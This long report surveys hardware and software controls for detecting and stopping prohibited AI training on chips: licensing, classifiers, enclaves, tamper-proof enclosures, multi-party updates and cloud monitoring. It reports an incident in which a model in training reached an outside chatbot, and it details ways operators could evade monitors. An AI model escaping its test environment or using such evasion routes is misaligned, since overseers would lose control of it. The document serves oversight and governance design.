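Forzani's module and Petrie's blocks behave in opposite ways if communication breaks down. A chip that runs until it receives a stop command fails open, meaning it keeps running if the command never arrives. An operator could exploit this by cutting the connection. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location that has no internet connection and is physically shielded.

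A chip that needs regular permission fails closed, meaning it stops if permission does not arrive. The allowance in each of Petrie's blocks starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so unplugging a stolen chip to move it would disable it until it received new licences. But ordinary accidents can also stop legitimate work. After a power cut, every chip in a data centre would need new licences before resuming work. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, to give operators time to repair a network fault, and emergency delivery of licences by satellite or on a physical storage device.

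Longer licences make the system more tolerant of outages, but they also let a prohibited job run for longer after the regulator withdraws permission. A hospital's AI system and an unlicensed training cluster might need different settings. Petrie also acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate use. The hardware would be hard to repair, which is one reason Nvidia objects in *no backdoors no kill switches no spyware* that a hardwired kill switch is a permanent flaw beyond the user's control.

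The classifier also needs a rule for missing scores. If a missing score counted as permission, operators would benefit from making the classifier crash, but if it counted as a breach, one bad software update could stop every chip that installed it. A regulator could instead make the response stricter the longer scores were missing, starting with an alert, then slowing the chip, and refusing the next licence only if the fault continued. The time allowed for repairs would have to be short enough that operators could not finish a prohibited job by repeatedly causing faults.

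### Which harms it could stop in time

The controls are far quicker than the decisions that would trigger them.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Check a stop command in Forzani's design | About 1 microsecond |
| Reach a steady slower speed in Ma and Forzani's prefill tests | About 4 to 57 microseconds |
| Collect readings for one decision | 5 to 30 seconds |
| Obtain five overlapping thirty-second windows | 90 seconds |
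| Exhaust Petrie's example licence | Up to 8 days |

Ninety seconds is about a thousandth of 1% of a 90-day training run. Even if an inspector took a whole day to check the evidence, the run would advance by only about 1%. Letting the device shut the chip down without human approval therefore gains little for the large runs that most concern regulators. A person can make the decision, and the fast hardware matters mainly because it will carry out that decision reliably.

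Automatic action makes more sense for short jobs. The classifier could collect dozens of windows during a twenty-minute fine-tuning run, but the run would probably finish before anyone reviewed them. Relying on automation here is awkward, though, because small jobs on single GPUs are also the easiest to disguise.

The device collects data in 30-second windows, which is too slow to block an individual harmful answer. At 50 tokens a second, a model would finish a 500-token answer in ten seconds. A probe on the model's activations could raise an alarm partway through the answer, leaving time for a control that acts within microseconds to stop it. But a GPU often serves many people at once, and stopping the chip would cut all of them off to block one request. The software that runs the model can instead end only that conversation, if the operator allows it.

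*EVAX* had to work much faster because the attacks it targets can leak a secret almost immediately. The hardware detectors it builds on take readings every 100 nanoseconds to a microsecond. Evidence of AI training accumulates over seconds or minutes, so a faster processor would not shorten the wait much.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips that recognised an unwanted workload and slowed it down. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, the company announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that its new RTX 3060 would detect the mining of Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on GPUs. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to operate it, would look for particular features of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the mining speed by about 50%. Nvidia also launched a separate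 line of processors for miners, so it had a commercial interest in selling to miners and gamers separately.

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle*, explained that it consisted almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, unlike games and most other computing. He had not seen the limiter activate during any other use of the card. Training is much harder to distinguish from inference because their arithmetic intensities overlap.

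The limiter's narrow target prevented false alarms but left large gaps. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter responded only to Ethereum's algorithm and its close relatives. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* described a test in which the card mined other currencies at full speed. A classifier that recognised the usual training methods but not evolution strategies might leave a regulator with a similar gap.

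An Nvidia spokesman quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the mining limiter. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver containing internal code that turned the limiter off in some configurations. The company admitted the mistake in March, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* recounts, and a later driver restored the limiter.

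In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling presented the change in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* as another attempt to discourage miners. Smith reported that this time the firmware required a minimum driver version, so owners could not go back to an older driver without the limiter. Petrie's licensing design includes the same protection against old software.

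Miners still found ways to recover the lost speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that by October 2022 they could mostly, if not entirely, circumvent the limiter. They had a direct financial incentive to do so, and they owned the cards and controlled the computers around them, as a data centre operator would. They faced no inspections or penalties. A regulator could add both, which might make even an imperfect limiter more effective than Nvidia's.

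Ethereum stopped using GPUs for mining in September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia removed the limiter with just a new driver. In PC Gamer's test, an RTX 3080 Ti mining a related currency went from 75 million hashes a second to over 103 million. The limiter had therefore been reducing its speed by about 27%, well below the advertised 50%.

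## Protecting the classifier inside the chip

Like Nvidia's mining limiter, a regulator's classifier would run on a machine whose owner may want to disable it. Every part of the system needs protection, from the sensors to the control that acts on the classifier's output, because an operator who can change any one part can defeat the whole system.

| Part | Effect if the operator can change it |
|---|---|
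| Readings | The classifier judges a workload that is not running |
| Feature code | Genuine readings produce misleading features |
| Weights and threshold | The classifier labels every workload as permitted |
| Score | The control receives a false verdict |
| Connection to the control | A correct verdict has no effect |

### From the sensors to the control

As described earlier, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need a protected way to read the counters, a signed channel and secure boot.

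The protected read path would let the monitoring program read values from a source that the operator's software cannot alter, such as an enclave at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Users can reset the existing counters, so O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that can be reset only under fixed conditions, such as when a licence is renewed.

Some values would also have to survive a restart. If the device counts flags over an hour, for example, switching the chip off and on must not reset the count. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving these values at regular intervals, perhaps hourly, and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails.

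The signed channel protects data on its way to the verifier. To stop an operator from resending a genuine report from an earlier, permitted job, the verifier can send a new random number each time and require the chip to include it in the report it signs.

Secure boot ensures that the chip runs the right classifier. The chip starts with a small program that the manufacturer has made permanent. This program calculates a hash of the next program, checks it against the manufacturer's signature, and runs the next program only if they match. Each program then checks the one after it. Rollback protection adds a minimum version number, so the chip also rejects older software even if its signature is valid. Rahman and Tajdari want the checks to cover the classifier's weights and feature code as well as the monitoring program.

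The checks should also cover the threshold and every other setting that affects the verdict. If the hardware measures a program but not its settings, an operator can change what the program does without changing the attestation. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service that emphasised this kind of gap. Secure boot shows only what the chip loaded at startup, not whether the classifier is still running an hour later. A control that requires a regular signal from the classifier would detect if it had stopped.

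Rahman and Tajdari's requirements end with the report to the verifier, because their system detects training but does not block it. A device that blocks work must also protect the score as it travels from the classifier to the control. If the classifier and control are on the same chip, a dedicated wire might be enough. If they are on separate chips, the classifier could sign and number its messages, much as Forzani's kill-switch module authenticates commands and rejects old ones.

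None of this requires the weights to be secret. Secrecy would make disguises harder to design, but according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it would probably be difficult to maintain against states and impossible under agreements that require an open mechanism. It is safer to assume the operator can read the weights and to focus on preventing changes to them.

### What GPU enclaves protect today

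Nvidia introduced an enclave with the H100 that lets customers run private work on someone else's machines. It calls this feature confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists it for the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, including one Rubin system where it covers a whole rack.

The customer's program runs on the host computer in a confidential virtual machine. The computer's main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the computer's owner cannot read it. The GPU starts up through a chain of signed firmware. The GPU and the virtual machine then establish encryption keys to protect the data and commands they exchange. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its main memory and NVLink connections to other GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts both.

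A firewall also blocks the host computer from accessing most of the GPU's control registers, the small stores that hold its settings and status. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million register locations on an H100. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues could not tell whether those 1,042 matter, because Nvidia does not document what most of these registers do.

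A regulator's device could reuse several of these features. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture, and only one of the chip's security processors can read it. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key it uses to sign attestations. Modified firmware should therefore produce a different key, which Nvidia's certificates would not cover.

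The main difficulty with confidential computing is that it protects the customer from the machine's owner, whereas a regulator needs protection from whoever is running the work. The customer's virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU. If the customer is breaking the rules, the encryption hides the evidence from the verifier.

Confidential mode also restricts what a monitor can measure. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that Nvidia's profiling tool stops recording kernels in this mode. The restriction is deliberate, because the records could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid still had figures for utilisation and power, so at least some of Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals probably remain available. A checker that reads kernel logs would have to run inside the protected area.

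Even there, a classifier in one virtual machine would not detect activity in the others. Gloria Z notes that the host could start a second virtual machine next to the one that the verifier has checked. Gloria Z roughly calculates that 1% of the computing power in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would be enough to reach 10^24 operations, the stricter threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days. A classifier therefore has to run beneath all the virtual machines, in the chip's firmware or hardware. It also has to work when confidential mode is off, because that mode is optional.

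Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight B200s. Inference slowed by only 1% to 3% with good settings, but by 30% to 40% with poor ones. Training slowed by 10% to 13%, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between GPUs. This is at least twice the 5% extra cost that developers could bear under regulation, according to the flexHEG guide. But confidential mode hides all of a customer's data. Protecting a classifier that reads nine numbers a second and occasionally signs a verdict should cause a much smaller slowdown.

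### What the makers exclude

Confidential computing does not guarantee that the GPU stays available. Gu and colleagues explain that anyone who controls the host computer can stop the GPU from working. This matters little for a chip that needs regular permission to run, because cutting the chip off only stops the operator's own work.

The exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks is more serious. Nvidia's threat model covers an owner who intercepts traffic between the main processor and the GPU or pulls the GPU out of its slot, but not one who opens the chip's package. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This is reassuring if the attacker has one chip and needs it to survive, but a government with thousands of chips could ruin some while it practised.

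Software built on these enclaves has the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models, treats the H100 as trusted hardware and leaves physical attacks out of scope, including swapping one GPU for another. A cloud company can partly fill this gap with locked cages and security cameras, but these do not help when the company or government under inspection owns the building and controls the cameras.

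Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial enclaves, both through software and through physical access. Gloria Z argues that this does not make the approach hopeless, since all complex systems have flaws and manufacturers have fixed many of those found in enclaves. This is a fair defence of enclaves in commercial clouds, but a weaker one for a treaty, where a single unpatched flaw known to a government could affect every chip of the same design.

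O'Gara and colleagues propose using simpler components, which would have fewer flaws. Enclaves on large processors share caches and other circuits with untrusted programs, and information can leak through them. A small, separate security processor avoids this sharing and leaves less to check. Engineers might prove mathematically that its most important code behaves as specified. A telemetry classifier suits such a processor because the 20-kilobyte network described earlier needs neither a virtual machine nor a fast chip. A classifier that reads text would be much harder to fit.

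The other defenses are meant to help even if someone defeats one layer of protection. Readings from additional sensors can contradict a false one, and inspectors can look for signs that somebody has opened the hardware. How well these defenses work depends on where the classifier is and what surrounds it.

### Where to put the classifier

The flexHEG guide considers many locations, which fall into four main groups.

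| Location | Data within reach | Ease of auditing | Whose help it needs | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing processor on the GPU | Potentially everything on the chip | Poor, because the design and firmware are proprietary | GPU designer | Shortest, through a firmware update |
| Separate chiplet beside the GPU | Whatever the designer connects to it | Good, if the design is open | GPU designer and manufacturer | About 4 to 8 years to displace older chips |
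| Network card, as an interlock | Traffic between servers, and possibly GPU memory | Good, if someone designs it for this purpose | Card maker and data centre operator | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Add-on board | Power use, and possibly GPU memory | Good, for the same reason | Server maker or data centre operator | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |

The times are the guide's estimates for a full flexHEG system, which would do much more than run a small classifier.

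The most convenient place for the classifier is a processor already on the GPU, such as the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and reportedly has access to everything on it, including the memory controllers. A signal that never leaves the chip is also hard to falsify. But outsiders would have to trust hardware they can hardly examine. Gu and colleagues had to use patents, driver code and intercepted messages to work out what the GPU's security processors do. They found Nvidia's own sources inconsistent about which processor handles attestation.

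A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that a manufacturer packages next to the main chip. It could contain only the classifier and its security functions, so its designers could publish the whole design without revealing how the GPU works. Verifiers could then scan randomly chosen chiplets and compare them with the published design. However, the flexHEG guide estimates that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

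The flexHEG guide favours the network card for a project run by outsiders. Data centre companies already replace these cards. Amazon, for example, uses its own instead of Nvidia's in some racks. The cards also have programmable processors and can encrypt traffic. A card designed as an interlock could observe and stop data on its way to other servers, but it would have to keep up with up to 800 gigabits a second.

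The network card is a better place to count operations across a large cluster than to classify the work of a single GPU. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the network card, so the card would miss most of the traffic of a job that fitted in one rack. It could collect other evidence by reading the GPU's memory directly, but confidential computing currently blocks such reads by other companies' devices. Nvidia would have to change that, which would make the plan somewhat less independent of the company.

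An add-on board could use a spare expansion slot or replace the module that manages the server. It would disturb the data centre least, and a flexHEG prototype already uses detailed power measurements. However, the board is not on the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings. It would also have no direct way to slow the GPU unless the GPU's designer provided one.

O'Gara and colleagues asked in 2025 how much access a secure processor would need to classify workloads reliably. More access puts more confidential data at risk and creates more places to attack. Rahman and Tajdari partly answered the question when they recognised most training from nine basic readings. Enforcing a rule against training therefore does not require the deepest access. A sensible design might run the classifier on the GPU, where it can reach the counters and the throttle, and use a separately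 made board to measure power and check that its readings agree with the GPU's. An operator would then have to defeat both, and the verifier would not have to rely entirely on Nvidia.

### The flexHEG processor and its enclosure

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor and its secure enclosure work separately, so different parties could make them. This might help two countries that do not trust each other's manufacturers.

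The flexHEG guide suggests further protecting against hidden sabotage by putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device. All three would run the same program and the device would follow the majority, so one compromised processor could not approve a prohibited job or block a permitted one on its own. The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and enough protected storage for months of logs.

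The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible signs if someone opens it. It deters a company or state that wants to appear compliant, provided inspectors visit. People have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in the Cold War, but secretly defeating the enclosures on a large share of a data centre's chips would be much harder. The guide estimates that adapting existing methods to AI hardware would take two to ten person-years of work, with results within one to three years.

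A tamper-responsive enclosure has to act before the attacker succeeds. One design embeds a conductive mesh in the walls and continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if anything cuts the mesh. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation. Each of several independent sensors should be able to trigger the response, so that defeating one is not enough. The sensors also need a battery, because an attacker could otherwise tamper with the chip while it is switched off, perhaps during shipping.

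The right response to tampering depends on whether the goal is to prevent false reports or to stop prohibited work. Erasing the signing keys prevents an attacker from producing false reports, but it may leave a working accelerator that the classifier no longer controls. To stop prohibited work by an operator who does not mind being caught, the response has to disable the accelerator permanently. It might apply a destructive voltage from a capacitor or ignite a thin layer of reactive material on the chip.

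Destroying the chip makes false alarms expensive. If each of 100,000 enclosures had only one false alarm in a thousand years, the data centre would still lose about 100 chips a year.

An enclosure can also provide its own key. Tiny manufacturing differences give each enclosure slightly different electrical properties, which a circuit can measure and turn into a secret key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recreate the key or decrypt anything that depends on it. This works without a battery, but generating the key can take seconds, while active sensors respond within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues would use the enclosure to recover the key at startup and sensors to guard it afterwards.

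Products with strong enclosures exist, but not for AI chips. When the flexHEG guide appeared in April 2025, four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although according to the guide, states probably could. Much of the research behind such enclosures concerns low-power chips, whereas a B200 can produce 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well, while one around both would have to let air or liquid through.

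### How much to enclose

An enclosure can hold a single chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are easier to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. But anyone who opens one, whether an attacker or a repair technician, gains access to more chips.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 shows how often repairs might be necessary. The run used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If 300 of those problems had required technicians to open an enclosure, and each enclosure had held one chip, they would have opened about 2% of the enclosures. With 72 chips in each, there would have been only 222 enclosures, and technicians would have opened each one 1.35 times on average, so an inspector could have learned very little from signs of opening.

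The manufacturer could instead put spare chips inside and leave faulty ones where they are. This is easier in a rack like the NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches, than in the grids that Google uses for its AI chips, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between others. The operator also has to pay for spares that may never run.

### Who can change the classifier

The classifier needs regular updates to catch new ways of disguising prohibited workloads, but whoever controls the updates also controls the device. On an ordinary phone or GPU, the manufacturer signs new firmware and the hardware accepts it. Under a treaty, one government could pressure the manufacturer to weaken the classifier for its allies or tighten it for its rivals.

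The flexHEG guide therefore proposes that each update require signatures from at least *k* of *n* parties. Each device stores all *n* parties' public keys. When an update arrives, the device calculates its hash, checks each signature against the hash and counts the parties that have provided a valid signature. It installs the update only if the count reaches *k*.

Any *k* of the *n* parties can push an update through, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. With five parties and *k* = 3, three can do either. Raising *k* to 4 makes a harmful update harder to pass, but also lets two parties block a useful one. If all five must sign, a state that is secretly training a model can veto an update that would detect the training.

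The number of signatures required can depend on the change. A small adjustment to the classifier's threshold, within limits agreed in advance, might need three signatures out of five, while replacing the whole program might need four. An update can also change the list of signers or the number required for later updates, so the parties would probably want these updates to be the hardest to approve.

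Operators also have to install the updates. A licence can specify the oldest acceptable version, so a chip with older software stops working when its current licence runs out. With three-month licences, an operator could avoid a new classifier for up to three months.

The parties might also want protection against updates that make their chips useless. The flexHEG guide suggests a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which a chip would always run, though perhaps at reduced speed. The parties would have to decide how much speed to guarantee, since a high guaranteed speed would leave little room for enforcement. Any security flaw in these minimum rules would remain unless the chip's owner agreed to fix it.

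All of this depends on the code that counts the signatures. If that code is part of ordinary GPU firmware, which Nvidia alone can sign, Nvidia could replace it and remove the requirement for other signatures. The multi-party check would therefore have to be in the chip's permanent startup code or in a separate guarantee processor. Attestation has a similar weakness, because anyone who can certify a hardware key can forge reports from a chip that does not exist. Gloria Z suggests spreading that power by requiring keys from several parties. Open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, would help those parties check the hardware that holds the keys, although the factories that make the hardware remain much harder to examine.

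## On-chip inference compared with software telemetry and declared workloads

New hardware is the slowest way to find out what AI chips are doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The paper's target was to have the hardware ready by 2027, because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may train important models in them for years afterwards. The estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has, and slower growth would keep the old chips useful for longer.

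Four other arrangements avoid at least part of that wait. A cloud provider could read the same counters with ordinary software. A verifier could attach its own power probe, or send the chip tasks and time the answers. Or the operator could declare what it is running, so that the hardware only has to check the declaration or refuse models that lack a certificate.

| | Classifier in the chip | Provider's software | Verifier's probe | Timed tasks | Declared work |
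|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could falsify it | Anyone who can break the chip's security | The provider | Anyone who can tamper with the probe | An operator with a second GPU of the same model | An operator who leaves work out |
| Detail | Potentially everything on the chip | Counters and customer records | Current, up to 10 million samples a second | How busy the chip is | Every declared operation |
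| Overhead | Negligible for basic counters | Negligible for basic counters | None on the GPU | Slower work or less free memory | Depends on how much the verifier rechecks |
| Privacy | Raw data can stay inside | Provider sees the readings | Fast readings can leak content | No access to content | Poor if people read the logs, better if hardware does |
| Updating | Signed update | New program | New program | New tasks | New rules |
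| Existing chips | Only through firmware | Nvidia GPUs since 2016 | Those with a power cable to clamp | Tested on two Nvidia models | Yes, with weaker security |
| Time to deploy | 3.7–7.9 years for new hardware | Almost none | Time to install probes and arrange access | Still experimental | Short in software, years in new hardware |

### Monitoring by the cloud provider

A cloud company could start monitoring now to learn whether a customer is training a model. Every Nvidia GPU since the 2016 Pascal generation provides the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, and customers cannot tamper with a monitoring program on the host machine.

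Collecting those readings adds almost no overhead, but the profiler that WAVE uses increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, so no provider could leave it on.

The provider also has information that a chip lacks, such as who the customer is, how many chips they rent and perhaps which licences they hold. If the classifier flags a permitted job, the provider can ask the customer about it and install a corrected classifier without collecting signatures from several governments.

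A customer can avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the customer buys 2 × 10^25 from each of six providers. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no single provider has anything to report. To detect this, providers would have to share records, and those records would be useful only if each provider could recognise training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari see their classifier as providing that missing ability.

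This is a strong case for using software in domestic regulation. Software covers chips already in use, and a government can fine or prosecute a provider that lies. The case is weaker when the provider is also the developer. Google, for example, rents out computing power and trains frontier models in its own data centres. Such a provider could make up its readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would detect this.

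### A software control already in use

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks all the company's research jobs involving inference and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs. The engine checks with Control Room before answering. After a stop order, every engine refuses requests with that ID within 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests.

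OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the job code themselves and change it often. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, nearly all research inference passes through a few shared code paths, which makes them a better place for a safeguard than the job code. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started outside the system. A regulator would have the same problem finding chips missing from its register, but without OpenAI's access to the whole network.

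The decision to stop a job comes from a separate monitoring system, in which a second model reviews what the first one does. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. That is much more than nine counters need, but the monitor reads content, so it can detect a model trying to escape its test environment, which the counters would show as an ordinary inference job.

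Detection needs a dependable link to a control that can stop a run, as an incident at OpenAI in September showed. A model in training had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A faster switch in the chip would not have resolved the staff's uncertainty. OpenAI's August rules already required teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a flag was false.

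Control Room would be a poor tool for a regulator enforcing a ban on training. It blocks requests for model output, which would stop a reinforcement learning run from generating new attempts, but ordinary pretraining makes no such requests. More importantly, OpenAI controls the engines, the job register and the stop command. The system protects OpenAI from its own models and mistakes. An outside verifier would still have to trust the company's claim that all its chips were connected.

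Even when software is used to control models, it depends on the hardware it runs on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further layers around research models, including virtual machines and barriers that cut whole clusters off from the internet. The company tests these by having its strongest models try to break out. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, still wants safety features built into the chips. According to TechRadar, he told a conference that current safety work "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware".

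### A probe outside the chip

A verifier that distrusts the operator's software can measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe, which in their proposal belongs to the auditor, and the operator cannot change its readings through software. The probe takes ten million samples a second, while the counters take one, and it was about as accurate as the counters in the tests described earlier.

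At two bytes per sample, a probe would produce 20 megabytes a second, and a data centre with 100,000 probes would produce 2 terabytes a second. Keeping one sample in 256, which hardly affected accuracy, would cut the total to about 8 gigabytes a second. Nine counters at four bytes each would need under 4 megabytes a second for the same data centre. Because the probes would produce so much more data, the verifier would probably have to classify their signal beside each GPU and send on only the result, which would also keep the revealing raw data inside the data centre.

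Installation may be a bigger obstacle. The probe clamps around the cables that feed power to a plug-in card. Many data-centre GPUs sit directly on a server board and have no separate cable, so the verifier would need a sensor built into the board or would have to measure several chips together. The probe also needs protection against tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need people on site more or less continuously. A state might accept that in a few declared data centres, but the probe would not help with chips whose location the regulator does not know.

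Putting probes on a random sample of GPUs would be cheaper. If 1% of the chips had probes and a secret training run used 300 chips chosen without regard to them, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of those 300 had a probe. But the operator can see the probes and run the training on chips without them. Sampling works only if the operator cannot tell which probes are active, or cannot move a job before an inspector attaches a probe.

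### Timing the chip's answers

Monfared and colleagues, who trust neither the GPU nor its host computer, send the GPU a task that takes a known time when the chip is otherwise idle. If the correct answer arrives late, something else is probably using the chip.

Three kinds of calculation were tested while language models ran on the same GPU. The hash puzzle requires finding an input whose hash falls below a target. The squaring task repeatedly squares a large number. Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores cannot speed up a single chain of squarings. The matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.

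| Task | GPU | No other work | With a 1.1-billion-weight model | With a 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s |
| Squaring | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s |

These are averages, and the hash puzzle's solving times vary widely because finding an answer is partly luck. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A verifier would need about 54 puzzles, taking 17 to 30 minutes, to separate an average of 19 seconds from one of 33 seconds with a margin of two standard errors on each side. The squaring task's time varied by only about 0.02 seconds on an idle chip, so a verifier could detect the delay from a single answer.

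However, the length of the delay doesn't reliably indicate the size of the other job. With a Llama 2 model that occupied 12 gigabytes, the squaring task took only 6.0 seconds, less time than with either of the smaller models. The Llama 2 model probably made more use of the tensor cores and left the general-purpose cores free.

The three calculations also use power and slow legitimate work while they run. A fourth test mostly avoids this by checking memory. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requests a hash that depends on that data and a new random number. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of this data, that delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is long enough to detect over a network.

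The test takes little time because the chip responds only occasionally, but the test's data fills 60 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory, so a 48-gigabyte model no longer fits. The test is therefore awkward to run on a busy commercial chip and better suited to one that its owner has declared idle, where nobody needs the memory.

None of the four tests can replace a classifier. Monfared and colleagues ran them against inference without trying to distinguish it from training, and report no false positive or false negative rates. They also propose using small rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that did a calculation, but these differences do not identify the individual chip, so another GPU of the same model could be substituted for it. The tests are more convincing as evidence of how much of a chip is in use than of what it is doing.

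### Checking a declaration

When a developer declares a workload, the task is to check that description rather than recognise an unknown job. In the most detailed version of the flexHEG proposal, the developer declares every operation on every block of data. These declarations form a compute graph, a record of the steps that produced each piece of data and the inputs to each step.

A guarantee processor could check the graph by recomputing a random fraction of the operations. If it rechecks a fraction *f* and the developer has misdescribed *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

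1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Rechecking one operation in a thousand would give about a 99.3% chance of catching a developer who misdescribed 5,000 operations. A training run involves far more operations than that, so even very sparse checks could expose a false description of a whole run.

A compute graph could also identify workloads that a classifier can't. When a chip generates text for reinforcement learning, its power use looks like inference. The graph would show the text being used later to update the weights, but only if it includes those later steps.

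The developer could submit the whole graph of operations in advance or declare each operation as it happens. Advance declarations suit fixed calculations but not mixture-of-experts models, which choose their subnetworks while running. Declaring operations as they happen avoids this problem but produces a long log. The flexHEG guide assumes ten kernels a second per chip and a kilobyte per description, or 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. That estimate looks optimistic. At 5,000 kernels a second per chip, the same cluster would produce 500 gigabytes a second unless the device could compress the descriptions.

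Random rechecking confirms the work that the operator declared, but the chip may also have had time for undeclared work. The verifier therefore needs to account for the remaining capacity. Power readings can limit the amount of hidden work, and the memory test could check that memory declared empty was not in use.

A less demanding option is to take snapshots of the chip's memory at random times and store only their hashes in secure hardware. If an auditor asks questions, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one to the next. The hashes prevent the developer from altering the snapshots undetected. Such an audit exposes trade secrets and takes skilled people a long time, so the guide suggests keeping the records on site unless there is an incident, or releasing them after a delay.

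Companies are already developing software for declaring workloads. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security use keys in the processors to sign a record of the software that a machine loaded, followed by the code and data used for training. This could verify a developer's claim about how it trained a particular model, but it could not stop the developer from training another one with different software.

Operators could also declare which chips will work together. In the flexHEG design, guarantee processors would ask an outside authority to approve the list and supply the approved chips' public keys. The processors would then encrypt their traffic so that only those chips could read it. This would enforce a limit on cluster size without inferring anything about the workload. The guide estimates that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing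 power, though dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently.

### Admitting only certified models

Another way to avoid guesswork is to restrict what the chip may load. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes GPUs that reject any model without a certificate from a compliance body. It compares these certificates to the HTTPS certificates that web browsers check.

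The comparison also shows a limit of the idea. An HTTPS certificate shows who controls a website, but a fraudulent shop can have a valid one. Similarly, a chip could check a hash and a signature to confirm that a model's weights are the ones a laboratory published, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is safe. The post acknowledges this and suggests certifying original models on the assumption that their developers built in reasonable safeguards.

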